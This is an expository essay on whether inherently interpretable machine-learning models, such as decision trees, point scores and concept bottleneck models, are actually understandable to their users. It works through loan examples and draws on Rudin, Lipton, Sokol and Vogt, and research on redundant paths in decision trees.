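# Are Inherently Interpretable Models Transparent to Their Users?

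## What does it mean to call a model inherently interpretable?

A machine-learning model is a formula or procedure that a computer fits to past examples and then uses to make predictions about new cases. Banks use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, and courts use them to estimate who will be arrested again. A model's features are the pieces of information it uses about each case, such as a person's age or number of late payments. A model is called inherently interpretable when its makers offer its own structure as the explanation of its predictions. Small decision trees and point scores are the familiar examples, and researchers have since designed neural networks to be interpretable in this way. A black box is a model whose workings are secret or too complicated for a person to follow.

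A model can be a black box because it is secret or because it is too complex for people to understand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Its documentation suggests that outsiders could understand the model if its owner published it. A deep neural network can be a black box even when anyone can download all its parameters.

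People commonly explain a black box's predictions by applying a separate procedure after training, which is called post-hoc explanation. One method fits a simple model to imitate the black box near a single case. Another highlights the pixels that most affected the output. A third reports a small change that would have reversed the result, such as that an applicant with $1,000 less debt would have got the loan. An inherently interpretable model should need none of these methods, because its explanation is "inseparable from the computation itself", as the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) puts it.

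### One loan, three models

Lending is a natural test case because American and European rules give clients a right to an explanation, as *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) notes. Suppose a bank wants to predict whether an applicant will default. The models below are toy examples with invented numbers, but the first two use features that the credit-scoring company FICO also uses. The applicant has three late payments, a debt ratio (the share of available credit used) of 35%, and an average account age of eight years.

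A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in predictions, called leaves. This one tests late payments first, and the outcome settles which test comes second:

- Fewer than two late payments, debt ratio of 50% or less: repays.
- Fewer than two late payments, debt ratio above 50%: defaults.
- Two or more late payments, accounts more than five years old on average: repays.
- Two or more late payments, accounts five years old or less: defaults.

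A person reads the tree by starting at the first test and following one path down. This applicant reaches the third leaf, so the tree predicts repayment, and the path gives the reason. The path also shows that the applicant's debt ratio did not affect the prediction.

An additive model sums a separate contribution from each feature. Here the contributions are points, and a total of four or more means a prediction of default:

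| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Late payments | none: 0; one: 1; two or more: 3 |
| Debt ratio | under 30%: 0; 30% to 50%: 1; above 50%: 3 |
| Average age of accounts | five years or less: 0; more than five years: −1 |

The applicant scores 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, so the prediction is again that they are likely to repay. A person reads the model one row at a time and then adds up the points. Every feature counts toward every applicant's score, so a debt ratio of 60% would raise the total to five and reverse the prediction, whereas in the tree it would change nothing.

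In general, an additive model has the form *score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …*, where each *f* is a shape function, the curve that shows how one feature's value changes the prediction. Some versions add terms for pairs of features. If every curve is a straight line, the model is an ordinary linear model. Real models are larger than the toy example. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes an additive model built for a 2018 FICO contest from data with 23 features.

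A concept bottleneck model suits inputs such as images or documents, where a single pixel or word means little on its own. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write it as *f(g(x))* in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Here *g* turns the input *x* into scores for concepts that people have named in advance, and *f* makes the prediction from those scores alone. For the loan, *x* might be a year of bank statements. *g* might give 0.9 for "irregular income", 0.2 for "frequent overdrafts" and 0.3 for "heavy debt", and *f* might weight them by 2, 1 and 2 and predict default at a total of 2 or above. The total is 2.6, mostly from irregular income, so the model predicts default. A loan officer who knows that the applicant's salary goes into an account at another bank can set the irregular income score to zero, a correction called an intervention. The total then falls to 0.8 and the model predicts repayment.

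Koh and colleagues built one model that grades arthritis in knee x-rays through ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and another that identifies 200 bird species through 112 attributes, such as wing colour. In both, *g* is a deep neural network that nobody can read. In the bird model, *f* is a single linear layer with one weight per concept for each species. In the x-ray model, *f* is a small neural network, so a user can learn how the concepts affect the grade only by changing their scores and watching the output. In such models, therefore, nothing before the concepts is readable, and the readable part helps a user only if the scores measure the concepts they are named after, which they don't always do.

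### Rudin's argument

Rudin describes a post-hoc explanation as usually a second model that reproduces most of a black box's behaviour. If it matched the black box everywhere, it could replace it, so an explanation that cannot replace the black box must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

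An imitation can also match a model's predictions without using the same variables. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history but not race. Because all three are correlated in American data, an imitation that used race could match most of the model's outputs, and it would wrongly suggest that the model predicts rearrest because a person is black. Rudin thinks that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted its own linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depends on race.

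Rudin also argues that, for data with meaningful features, the difference in accuracy between readable models and black boxes is often negligible. If readable models were much less accurate, an imperfect explanation of a better model might be worth having. She cites a list of three rules, using only age, sex and number of past offences, that predicted rearrest in a Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS, which has more than 130 inputs. She concludes that people should use models that are their own explanation for high-stakes decisions. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adds "if possible" to this recommendation and exempts low-stakes uses such as advertising. Critics answer that the choice between a readable model and an explained black box is a false dichotomy.

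What counts as interpretable on this view? Rudin declines to give an all-purpose definition. An interpretable model is one whose form obeys constraints that suit its domain, so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject. A lender might require that the predicted risk never fall as late payments rise. For tables of meaningful features the usual constraint is sparsity, meaning few rules or few terms, while for photographs sparsity makes no sense, since nobody wants a classifier that depends on six pixels. A training algorithm can build the constraint in by choosing the model that minimises

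*share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model*,

where size might be the number of leaves in a tree. With λ = 0.01, the four-leaf loan tree would gain a fifth leaf only if that leaf cut the training error by at least one percentage point.

The definition describes how people build a model but leaves open whether its users will find it clear. Rudin and colleagues concede that a model fitted under such constraints is not necessarily interpretable enough to use. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) had already complained in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that researchers tend to declare a whole class of models interpretable and then optimise within it, on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it".

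### Three senses of transparency

A model is transparent when people can inspect how it works. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) found that people who call a model transparent may be referring to any of three properties.

Simulatability is the strictest standard and applies to the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. The four-leaf tree easily meets this standard. Lipton notes that a tree may have a great many nodes and still need only a short path for any one case. For example, a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves takes ten tests per applicant, though hardly anyone could hold the whole tree in mind.

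A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own, like a row of the points table. A model with obscure features is not decomposable, and the parts can mislead even when the features are plain. In Lipton's example, a linear model that predicts flu may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

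Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, but they generally can't prove this for deep networks. The term's meaning has since changed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts current models by Lipton's three headings and applies this one to models whose path from input to output can be fully inspected. That usage is closer to general openness than to anything about training.

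Lipton uses the three senses to dispute the common belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. The belief holds in the algorithmic sense. But a linear model with thousands of features is not simulatable, and one that uses heavily engineered features is not decomposable. Human cognition is limited, so a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He concludes that linear models, rules and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense.

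In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) compare a regression on five features with one on 10,000. Someone can understand the first as five factors that add up. The second is also a sum of factors, and each coefficient still has its meaning, but that description explains nothing to most audiences. Merry and colleagues expect that no usable picture of the whole model exists unless the features fall into groups that mean something to the reader. They therefore distinguish a model that is explainable from one that somebody has actually explained.

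### Faithfulness and comprehension

An explanation may lack faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model computes. Even when an explanation is exact, the reader may not understand it, which is a failure of comprehension. For example, a regression on 10,000 features is perfectly faithful because it serves as its own explanation, but almost nobody comprehends it.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical text classifier that highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, but the highlights show nothing about how the classifier works. Better user performance therefore does not prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also do not accept the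 label "inherently interpretable" without evidence. Researchers once applied it to attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly a language model draws on each word, but later work cast doubt on whether those weights reflect the model's reasoning.

Some researchers would rather combine the question of whether an explanation is true with the question of whether people can use it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes calling an explanation faithful if people who have seen it can better predict what the model will do in similar cases. This offers a way to measure faithfulness, which is otherwise hard to do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating it as an open problem, with different proxies capturing different aspects of it. But a failed prediction is ambiguous, because the explanation may have been false or the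 observer may have been unable to use it. A printed decision tree avoids this ambiguity because the tree is the model's calculation, so a failed prediction must come from how the reader used it.

Comprehension also varies with the reader. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) calls a model interpretable to a user if that user, reasoning about the same case in their own terms, always reaches the model's result, and partly interpretable if this holds only for some inputs. Nobody can check every input, since even a ten-by-ten grid of black and white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. The sequel, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), adds the premise that users have limited capacity. A rule with a thousand conditions may be well defined, but no human can process it.

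In practice, then, researchers give people a sample of cases and see what they can do. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, argue that the behaviour of users, and not the intuition of the modeller, should define what is interpretable. Four abilities matter most:

- **Predicting the output.** Given an input and the model, a person works out what the model will predict. This is simulatability as an experimenter measures it, by comparing the person's guess with the model's output.
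- **Saying what drove it.** A doctor with a mortality score wants to know which of the patient's characteristics produced it, as *Before the Clinic* (2025) describes. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a harder version, in which the person must say what would have to change for the prediction to come out differently.
- **Catching errors.** The person notices that a prediction is wrong and departs from it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far people moved away from a model's price for apartments that it badly overvalued.
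- **Deciding better.** The person does the real job, such as diagnosing patients, more accurately with the model's help than without it.

Having one of these abilities does not guarantee the others. A clerk could trace the four-leaf loan tree correctly and name the deciding test every time, yet still miss its worst flaw. For two applicants who have each used 95% of their credit and whose accounts are eight years old, the tree predicts default for the one with no late payments and repayment for the one with three. Each path looks reasonable on its own, so noticing the flaw requires comparing the two branches and knowing enough about lending to object.

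## Is the choice between an interpretable model and an explained black box a real one?

Rudin offers two options for a high-stakes decision: a model that is its own explanation, or a black box with a separate and partly wrong explanation attached. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, reply that the line between the two is blurred. ("Ante-hoc" is the opposite of post-hoc and means built into the model.) They agree with Rudin that explanations of black boxes are too unreliable for fields such as medicine. But they deny that people will understand a model just because they can inspect it. Together with related work, their reply comes to four premises:

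1. Interpretability comes in degrees and depends on who is looking at the model.
2. Nobody understands a large transparent model until a person or a program has processed it, and that processing happens after training.
3. An explanation computed exactly from a model's structure is faithful even though it is post hoc.
4. A model designed to explain itself may still give unfaithful explanations.

If all four hold, calling a model "inherently interpretable" doesn't guarantee that people understand it or that its explanations are true. Some post-hoc explanations would also be as true as those an inherently interpretable model is supposed to give.

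### Interpretable to whom?

Rudin defines one kind of black box as a function too complicated for any human to comprehend. Sokol and Flach (2021) object in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* that understanding comes in degrees and varies with a person's knowledge and mental capacity. Sokol and Vogt add that an interpretable model is usually defined as one whose form obeys constraints from its field, and that this definition presupposes a reader who knows both the field and the technique. A model can meet that definition for its engineers and still be opaque to the patients whose risk it predicts.

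Opponents of post-hoc explanation mostly accept this. Rudin herself describes a spectrum that runs from models in which people understand how all the variables act together to models with a single light constraint, such as that the prediction must rise with one variable. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should stop trying to explain black boxes, and it too treats opacity as relative to the person. Yet it defines interpretable AI as AI that developers and domain experts can directly understand, so a model can qualify even if no lay user understands it.

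But this premise alone doesn't show that the choice is unreal. Every reader would find a four-leaf tree much easier to understand than a network with a billion parameters, so a lender deciding between them faces a real choice. Intermediate cases are harder. Rudin suggests that governments might ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A regulator enforcing that rule would have to decide whether a tree with 1,024 leaves counts as interpretable, and for whom.

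Sokol and Vogt also say what an open model needs before anyone understands it. They write it as

*Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Context)*

where the bar means "given". Transparency is whatever the model lays open, such as its branches or weights. Context is the situation in which people use the model, including what they already know. Reasoning is the work that a person or a program does on the open parts with the help of that knowledge, and understanding is the result. Nobody can calculate anything with this formula, but it does separate three reasons why an open model may stay obscure.

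The visible parts of an interpretable model may mean nothing to people. Sokol and Vogt give the example of a short linear model that no amount of reasoning will make clear, because its inputs are embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent a text or an image.

The reader may also lack background knowledge. Sokol and Flach point out that understanding a linear model requires some knowledge of how its features are scaled and correlated. Suppose a credit score rises by 0.001 points per dollar of income and falls by 5 points per late payment. Someone who compares only the two weights will think that income hardly matters, although a $20,000 difference in income changes the score by 20 points.

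Finally, the reader may reason badly. Sokol and Vogt cite an experiment in which people shown a drawing of a decision tree tended to pick the feature tested first as the most important, though it is not always so.

Being able to carry out the model's calculation doesn't prove that a user understands the model either. Sokol and Flach compare this to the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. They would rather test understanding as teachers do, by questioning people about what they have learned.

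### When the model is too large to read

Sokol and Vogt's main example is a large decision tree, which is transparent but not interpretable because nobody can take in the whole tree. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) likewise holds that models of the supposedly interpretable types are interpretable only if they meet conditions on size, such as sparsity. A program can make a large tree understandable again by extracting a few short rules from it or finding the part that bears on one case. Because the program works on a finished model, its output is a post hoc explanation.

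Rudin grants that a model may run to several pages, but she doesn't think this defeats her position. She describes a lending model that denies credit if any one condition on a list is true. Three of the conditions might be:

- a short credit history and at least one bad past trade (a trade is a credit account);
- at least four bad past trades;
- at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades.

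The full list could have hundreds of entries. If a client meets the third condition, the bank only needs to show her that one to explain the denial, because the model would have denied her whatever the rest of her record looked like.

Such an excerpt is short and true, but it has limits. Rudin assumes that the bank must justify only its denials. To explain an approval this way, the bank would have to show that every condition on the list is false. A client who meets two conditions but hears about only one may also fix that one and be denied again. Sokol and Vogt note more generally that excerpts can be truthful but give only a partial view. The client learns why she was turned down, but an auditor who wants to know how the model treats young borrowers learns almost nothing from her excerpt.

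The two sides, then, nearly agree on the facts. Rudin takes the excerpt as evidence that a large model can still serve as its own explanation. Sokol and Vogt give much of the credit to whoever or whatever chose the excerpt, and they note that a reliable algorithm can choose it for readers who lack the expertise. Their premise about processing is therefore correct, and Rudin's own remedy is an example of it. The premise would damage her case only if processing a model after training made the result untrustworthy, which it doesn't have to do.

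### A rule from a tree and a rule from a surrogate

Suppose that two banks reject the same applicant, who has used 62% of her available credit and whose accounts are four years old on average. (The numbers are invented.)

Bank A uses a decision tree with 1,024 leaves, each reached through ten tests. A program follows the applicant's path and prints its ten conditions as a rule. It then looks at the neighbouring leaf, which shares the first nine conditions and differs only in the last, whether her accounts are more than five years old on average. That leaf predicts repayment, so the program can report that the tree would have accepted her if the average age of her accounts had been more than five years and nothing else had changed. Sokol and Vogt recommend using two adjacent leaves this way. The rule and the report are both exactly right because the program took them directly from the model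 that made the decision.

Bank B uses a neural network. The bank's program makes 1,000 slightly altered copies of the application, collects the network's prediction for each, and fits a simple rule to the results: reject anyone with a debt ratio above 50%. This rule is a surrogate, a second model that stands in for the network. It agrees with the network on 920 of the 1,000 copies, and it is much easier to read than ten conditions. But the 80 copies on which they disagree might include every copy with a debt ratio between 45% and 50%, all of which the network rejects. If the applicant trusted the rule and brought her ratio down to 48%, Bank B would reject her again.

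Both explanations are post hoc, because a separate program produced each one after training, but they come from different sources. Sokol and Vogt call an explanation endogenous if it comes directly from the model and uses the model's own features, and exogenous if it comes from a second model or translates the data into other terms. An endogenous explanation is truthful no matter when someone computes it. This is the most important of the four premises, and the example supports it.

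Rudin argues that explanations must be wrong, and Afroogh and colleagues argue that a black box would simply be interpretable if a second model were completely faithful to it. Both arguments are about copies of an entire model, so they don't apply to Bank A's rule, which covers only one small region of the tree and is right throughout that region. Rudin could answer that by "explanation" she means only a separate model that imitates a black box. In that case, she would not disagree with Sokol and Vogt about Bank A.

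The argument also doesn't apply to some explanations of real black boxes. Bank B could drop the surrogate and run an altered application through the network. If the network accepts the applicant at a debt ratio of 44%, the bank can truthfully tell her that she would have been accepted at that ratio. Sokol and Vogt consider such counterfactuals, which describe a change that would reverse the outcome, truthful but incomplete. A counterfactual doesn't show how the network reached its decision, and it doesn't carry over to the next applicant.

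Rudin's main complaint about counterfactuals, however, is that the applicant needs to hear about the change that is easiest for her, and the lender doesn't know which change that is. One person could more easily pay off $5,000 of debt, while another could more easily find a better-paid job. This complaint applies just as much to Bank A, whose applicant learns that her accounts should be older and can do little except wait. The full rule is true, but it doesn't help her much either, because its ten conditions exceed the limit of about seven items that Rudin herself cites for what people can handle at once. Bank B's advice is clear, but it may be false.

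Barbiero and colleagues require a user's reasoning to match the model's results, and they point out that a surrogate adds to what must be checked. The surrogate must match the black box, and the user's reasoning must match the surrogate. Suppose Bank B's rule matches the network in 92% of cases and the applicant applies the rule correctly in 90%. In the worst case, her expectations match the network in only 82%. Because a misunderstanding could come from a mismatch at either step, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) studies misreadings with inherently transparent models, whose explanations are sure to be truthful.

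### Interpretable by design but unfaithful

Bank A's explanation is reliable because the whole tree can be inspected and its features are easy to understand. Many neural networks described as interpretable can be inspected only in part. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) uses the dispute over attention weights to show how explanations from such models can be unreliable.

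In the older language models at issue, a recurrent network processes a sentence word by word and produces a list of numbers for each position. The model then predicts from a weighted sum of these lists. The attention weights are the weights in that sum, so they show exactly how much each list counts. They don't necessarily show how much each word counts, although researchers interpreted them that way, because the recurrent network can mix information from different words or move it from one position to another. For example, in a review that says "not good", the model might put most of its weight on the position of "good", where the list of numbers already includes information from "not". Someone looking at the weights would conclude that the word "good" led the model to call the review negative.

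Madsen and colleagues find the same flaw in neural modular networks, which answer a question by assembling a small program. The program might find certain items, filter them, and then take the largest number. Anyone can read the program, but each step is a neural network, and there is little guarantee that the step called "filter" actually filters.

These cases show that a model designed to be interpretable can still produce unfaithful explanations. They don't count against decision trees or additive models with plain features, which have no hidden component before the readable part. The attention weights were accurate about the quantities they weighted, and the error was to read them as weights on words. A user can make the same error with any model whose readable part takes its input from an unreadable one.

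Madsen and colleagues treat interpretable design and post-hoc explanation as two paradigms with incompatible beliefs. Followers of interpretable design believe that people can explain only models designed for it, while followers of post-hoc explanation believe that people can explain black boxes too, however hard that may be. Madsen and colleagues are as critical of post-hoc explanation as they are of interpretable design. Methods that rank input features by importance often disagree with one another. Probing, which looks for grammatical properties inside a language model, has found them about as strongly in untrained models as in trained ones.

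The paper then describes three approaches that fit neither paradigm. Developers can train a model so that a chosen explanation method becomes faithful to it. They can have a model produce an explanation along with its answer, as chatbots do, though Madsen and colleagues see little evidence that such explanations are faithful. Or they can build a model so that faithfulness is easy to measure.

The third approach tests whether a word matters to a prediction by deleting it and checking whether the prediction changes. This test is ordinarily unreliable because a sentence with gaps looks unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may change the prediction. Researchers avoid this problem by training the model on sentences with gaps as well. They have done this with general-purpose language models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2, without restricting the models' architecture. The explanations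 still come from a separate search, but the model's design makes them testable. So the choice is not only between an interpretable model and an explained black box.

All of this concerns whether explanations are true. Madsen and colleagues set aside whether people understand them, as a separate question.

### The case for interpretable design

The worked example suggests a better argument for interpretable models than the claim that people can simply read them: a model's design determines which explanations are available afterwards. A program can extract exact rules from a tree because the tree's parts are tests on meaningful features. With an ordinary neural network, a program can only imitate the network or try out inputs.

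*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues along these lines. It accepts that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but says success isn't guaranteed because standard training optimises only for prediction. Nothing in that process creates variables that both drive the output and help people explain it. *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations* starts from the finding that different post-hoc methods systematically disagree about the same predictions of the same model. It calls for neural networks that are interpretable by design rather than a return to traditional interpretable models. It also says people need explanations that are real-time, accurate, actionable, human-interpretable and consistent. Drawing explanations from the model itself helps make them accurate, but doesn't by itself make them actionable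 or easy for people to interpret, as Bank A's applicant found.

Barbiero and colleagues think that the field has lacked a definition that engineers can build from. Defining an interpretable model as one whose results users can predict gives an engineer no hint of how to design one. Under their definition, any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and a suitable translation into that user's terms, and the engineer's job is to make this checkable. They recommend models that predict from a small set of named concepts. With ten yes-or-no concepts, a complete check covers at most 1,024 combinations, whereas nobody could check every possible image. Relying on this smaller check requires two demanding conditions. The concepts must keep all the information that matters for the prediction, and the user must understand each name to mean what the concept represents in the model.

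*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) develops the definition further using symmetries, which are changes that should leave an explanation's meaning intact. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that this account doesn't explain how violating a symmetry leads to concrete failures. It also warns of a streetlight effect, in which researchers who favour easily interpreted structure may overlook other structure that affects what a model does.

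Another objection to post-hoc explanation also applies to inherently interpretable models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that even a faithful explanation can be arbitrary, because of what it calls the Rashomon problem. Many different models (a Rashomon set) may fit the same data about equally well, and each would give different reasons. Rudin acknowledges that small changes in the training data can produce a completely different decision tree. She regards this as an advantage, because experts can choose the tree that makes most sense to them. But a rejected applicant might object that an equally accurate tree would have given another reason for her rejection, or would not have rejected her.

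Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* notes that people trust human experts who decide well but describe their own reasoning inaccurately. He argues that approximate explanations can likewise support scientific knowledge if researchers state their limits and test them. For instance, a model might suggest which biological mechanism underlies a disease, and researchers could then check the suggestion with an experiment. Madsen and colleagues make a similar allowance for drug discovery. This defence works where someone will run the experiment, but a rejected loan applicant usually cannot test the reason she was given, so it matters much more to her that the reason was true to begin with.

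### What is left of the dichotomy

The choice is real insofar as it concerns where an explanation comes from. An explanation derived exactly from the model that made the decision cannot misstate what the model did, whereas one from a surrogate can. Fully open models have an advantage here because they provide exact reasons for every prediction. But this distinction is different from the one between ante-hoc and post-hoc explanations. Exact excerpts from a decision tree are faithful even though they are post hoc, and attention weights have misled people about which words mattered despite being part of the model.

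The distinction fails in assuming that people understand a model they can inspect. Whether they understand it depends on its size, what its features mean, what they know, and often a program that selects what to show them.

European law now makes a similar distinction. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal. An expert appointed by a Viennese court concluded that the company owed her, among other things, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the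 intervals within which different data received the same value. In effect, the expert wanted the company to make its model transparent to her.

The Court held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It ruled that a company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the process doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The Court added that the national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

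Rudin had complained that the EU's data protection law did not make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate or faithful to the model. The words "actually applied" partly address her complaint, and they seem to rule out a surrogate that describes a different procedure. But the judgment doesn't require the model itself to be interpretable. On this reading, Bank A could not satisfy the law by printing all 1,024 leaves of its tree, but Bank B might satisfy it with a counterfactual it had checked against its network.

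## When does a decision tree become too large to follow?

The depth of a decision tree is the number of tests on its longest path. If every path has *d* tests, the tree has 2ᵈ leaves, because each level of tests doubles the number of leaves. A single prediction still uses only *d* tests, so a person can trace one applicant's path through a tree too large to read in full.

Some faults, such as the four-leaf loan tree's odd treatment of late payments, show up only when a reader compares leaves. The number of possible comparisons grows even faster than the number of leaves:

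| Tests per prediction | Leaves | Pairs of leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 64 | 2,016 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 |

Sokol and Vogt point out that a tree narrows down the cases one test at a time, so anyone studying one group of cases can ignore most of the tree. For example, a reader who suspects a problem with late payments can go straight to the branches that deal with them. But this doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the tree has a fault anywhere.

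Trees trained on real data are rarely full. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs. One program, limited to a depth of six, produced a tree for predicting people's incomes that had 42 leaves out of a possible 64. The other had no depth limit, and on data about American road deaths it produced a tree of depth 60 with 9,969 nodes (tests and leaves together). A full tree of that depth would have more than 10¹⁸ leaves, so this one is extremely lopsided. Some of its paths contain more than 40 tests, which is too many for most people to hold in mind.

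Many of the most accurate models for tabular data are ensembles, which combine the predictions of hundreds of trees. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) gives an example based on an American social survey with 4,000 respondents. A tree with four leaves accounts for 28% of the variation in household income among people it was not trained on (an R² of 0.28). An ensemble of 500 trees of depth six accounts for 55%. Each of those trees has up to 64 leaves, so describing the whole ensemble takes up to 32,000 rules.

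Following one case is no longer easy either, because the ensemble adds up one leaf from every tree. To reproduce a single prediction, a person would have to follow 500 paths and carry out as many as 3,000 tests. Leo Breiman, the statistician who introduced random forests, a kind of ensemble, wrote that "on interpretability, they rate an F". However, ten rules that Liu and colleagues extracted from their ensemble reached 0.50, so a model can be much more accurate than a four-leaf tree and still be far smaller than the ensemble.

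### Conditions that make no difference

Breiman gave single trees an A+. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, dispute that grade, and their objection applies even to very small trees. Suppose that a model has two yes/no features and should predict 1 if either of them is 1, a rule that logicians write as *x₁* OR *x₂*. A tree for this rule has three paths:

- *x₁* = 1: predict 1.
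- *x₁* = 0 and *x₂* = 1: predict 1.
- *x₁* = 0 and *x₂* = 0: predict 0.

A case with *x₁* = 0 and *x₂* = 1 follows the middle path, which contains both conditions, but *x₂* = 1 is enough to determine the prediction because the tree would also have predicted 1 if *x₁* had been 1. A lender might refuse anyone who has gone bankrupt or missed rent. If it copied its reasons from the tree, it would tell some applicants that it refused them because they had never gone bankrupt and had missed rent.

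A minimal sufficient set is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are, and which loses that guarantee if any feature is dropped. Izza and colleagues call a path redundant if its features are not a minimal sufficient set. This happens when the rest of the path guarantees the same prediction whichever way one of its tests turns out. The four-leaf loan tree has no redundant paths, because each path has two conditions and neither alone guarantees the prediction.

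Izza and colleagues found a path with a redundant condition in a decision tree that Interpretable AI, a commercial program, learned from a textbook dataset about whether to play tennis. The path checks that the day is humid and overcast, and predicts play. But the tree predicts play on every overcast day, so the humidity is irrelevant. A person who read the path as a list of reasons might conclude that high humidity is good for tennis.

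Better training cannot always remove the problem. Izza and colleagues (2022) extend the rule above to *m* yes/no features, so that the model should predict 1 if any of them is 1. Whichever feature a tree tests first, a value of 1 settles the prediction, and a value of 0 leaves the same problem with one feature fewer. Any tree that gets all cases right must therefore contain a path with *m* − 1 zeros followed by a single 1. The last of these *m* conditions is enough by itself, so with 20 features, 19 of the 20 conditions are redundant. Because *m* can be any number, there is no limit to how many redundant conditions a path can have.

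The 2020 paper proves a similar result using a tree that would become less accurate if any test were removed. So even a tree that is as small as possible can have long, redundant paths.

Rudin's long list of conditions for denying credit is a rule of this kind. If the bank rewrote the list as a tree, a client's path could contain dozens of conditions that she didn't meet as well as the one that she did. The predictions would stay the same, but the change in form would make the reason for her denial longer.

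### How common redundant paths are

On average, 32.1% of the paths were redundant in the capped trees that Izza and colleagues trained, and 46.9% in the trees from the other program. The share varied widely between trees. A capped tree for lending data had 23 paths, 73% of them redundant, while one for recognising handwritten digits had 61 paths, none of them redundant.

The redundant paths in the lending tree covered 80% of all possible combinations of feature values. Many of those combinations may never occur, so the share of real applicants with a redundant path could be higher or lower.

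Izza and colleagues also checked 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications. Every tree had at least one redundant path, and the share of redundant paths ranged from 11% to 80%. Some of these percentages sound worse than they are because the trees are small. Eight of them have only three paths, so a single redundant path makes up 33%. In a larger tree from a medical application, 65% of the 20 paths were redundant. Izza and colleagues worry that in such a case the unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter.

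Some programs search for trees with the best possible balance between accuracy and size. In four trees from two such programs, 55% to 75% of the paths contained unnecessary conditions. One of the four predicts rearrest and has only five paths. For a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes, the path includes all three facts, although age and prior offences are enough to determine the prediction. A defendant shown that path might reasonably ask why it included a clean juvenile record. Another tree, which classifies finished games of tic-tac-toe, has a path with conditions on five squares, although two of those conditions are enough.

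The gap between the number of tests on a path and the number of features needed to determine its prediction is largest in deep trees. In the road-deaths tree, nine features were enough on a path with 48 tests. In a tree for thyroid disease, five or six were enough on a path with 40 tests. Part of this gap arises because a deep tree often tests the same feature several times along a path, with a different threshold each time, but a reader still has to go through all the tests to find that out.

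### Shortening a path

A redundant path still correctly describes how the tree reached its prediction, and every case that meets all the path's conditions receives that prediction. In the example, the tree had to test *x₁* before it could get to *x₂*. But readers would be wrong to assume that every condition on the path was needed for the prediction.

A program can remove the unnecessary conditions by testing one feature at a time. It lets the feature take any value and checks whether the case could then reach a leaf with a different prediction. If not, it drops the feature. On the path with *x₁* = 0 and *x₂* = 1, the program first lets *x₁* vary. The only leaf that predicts 0 requires *x₂* = 0, so the case still cannot reach it, and the program drops *x₁*. When *x₂* can also vary, the case can reach that leaf, so the program keeps *x₂*.

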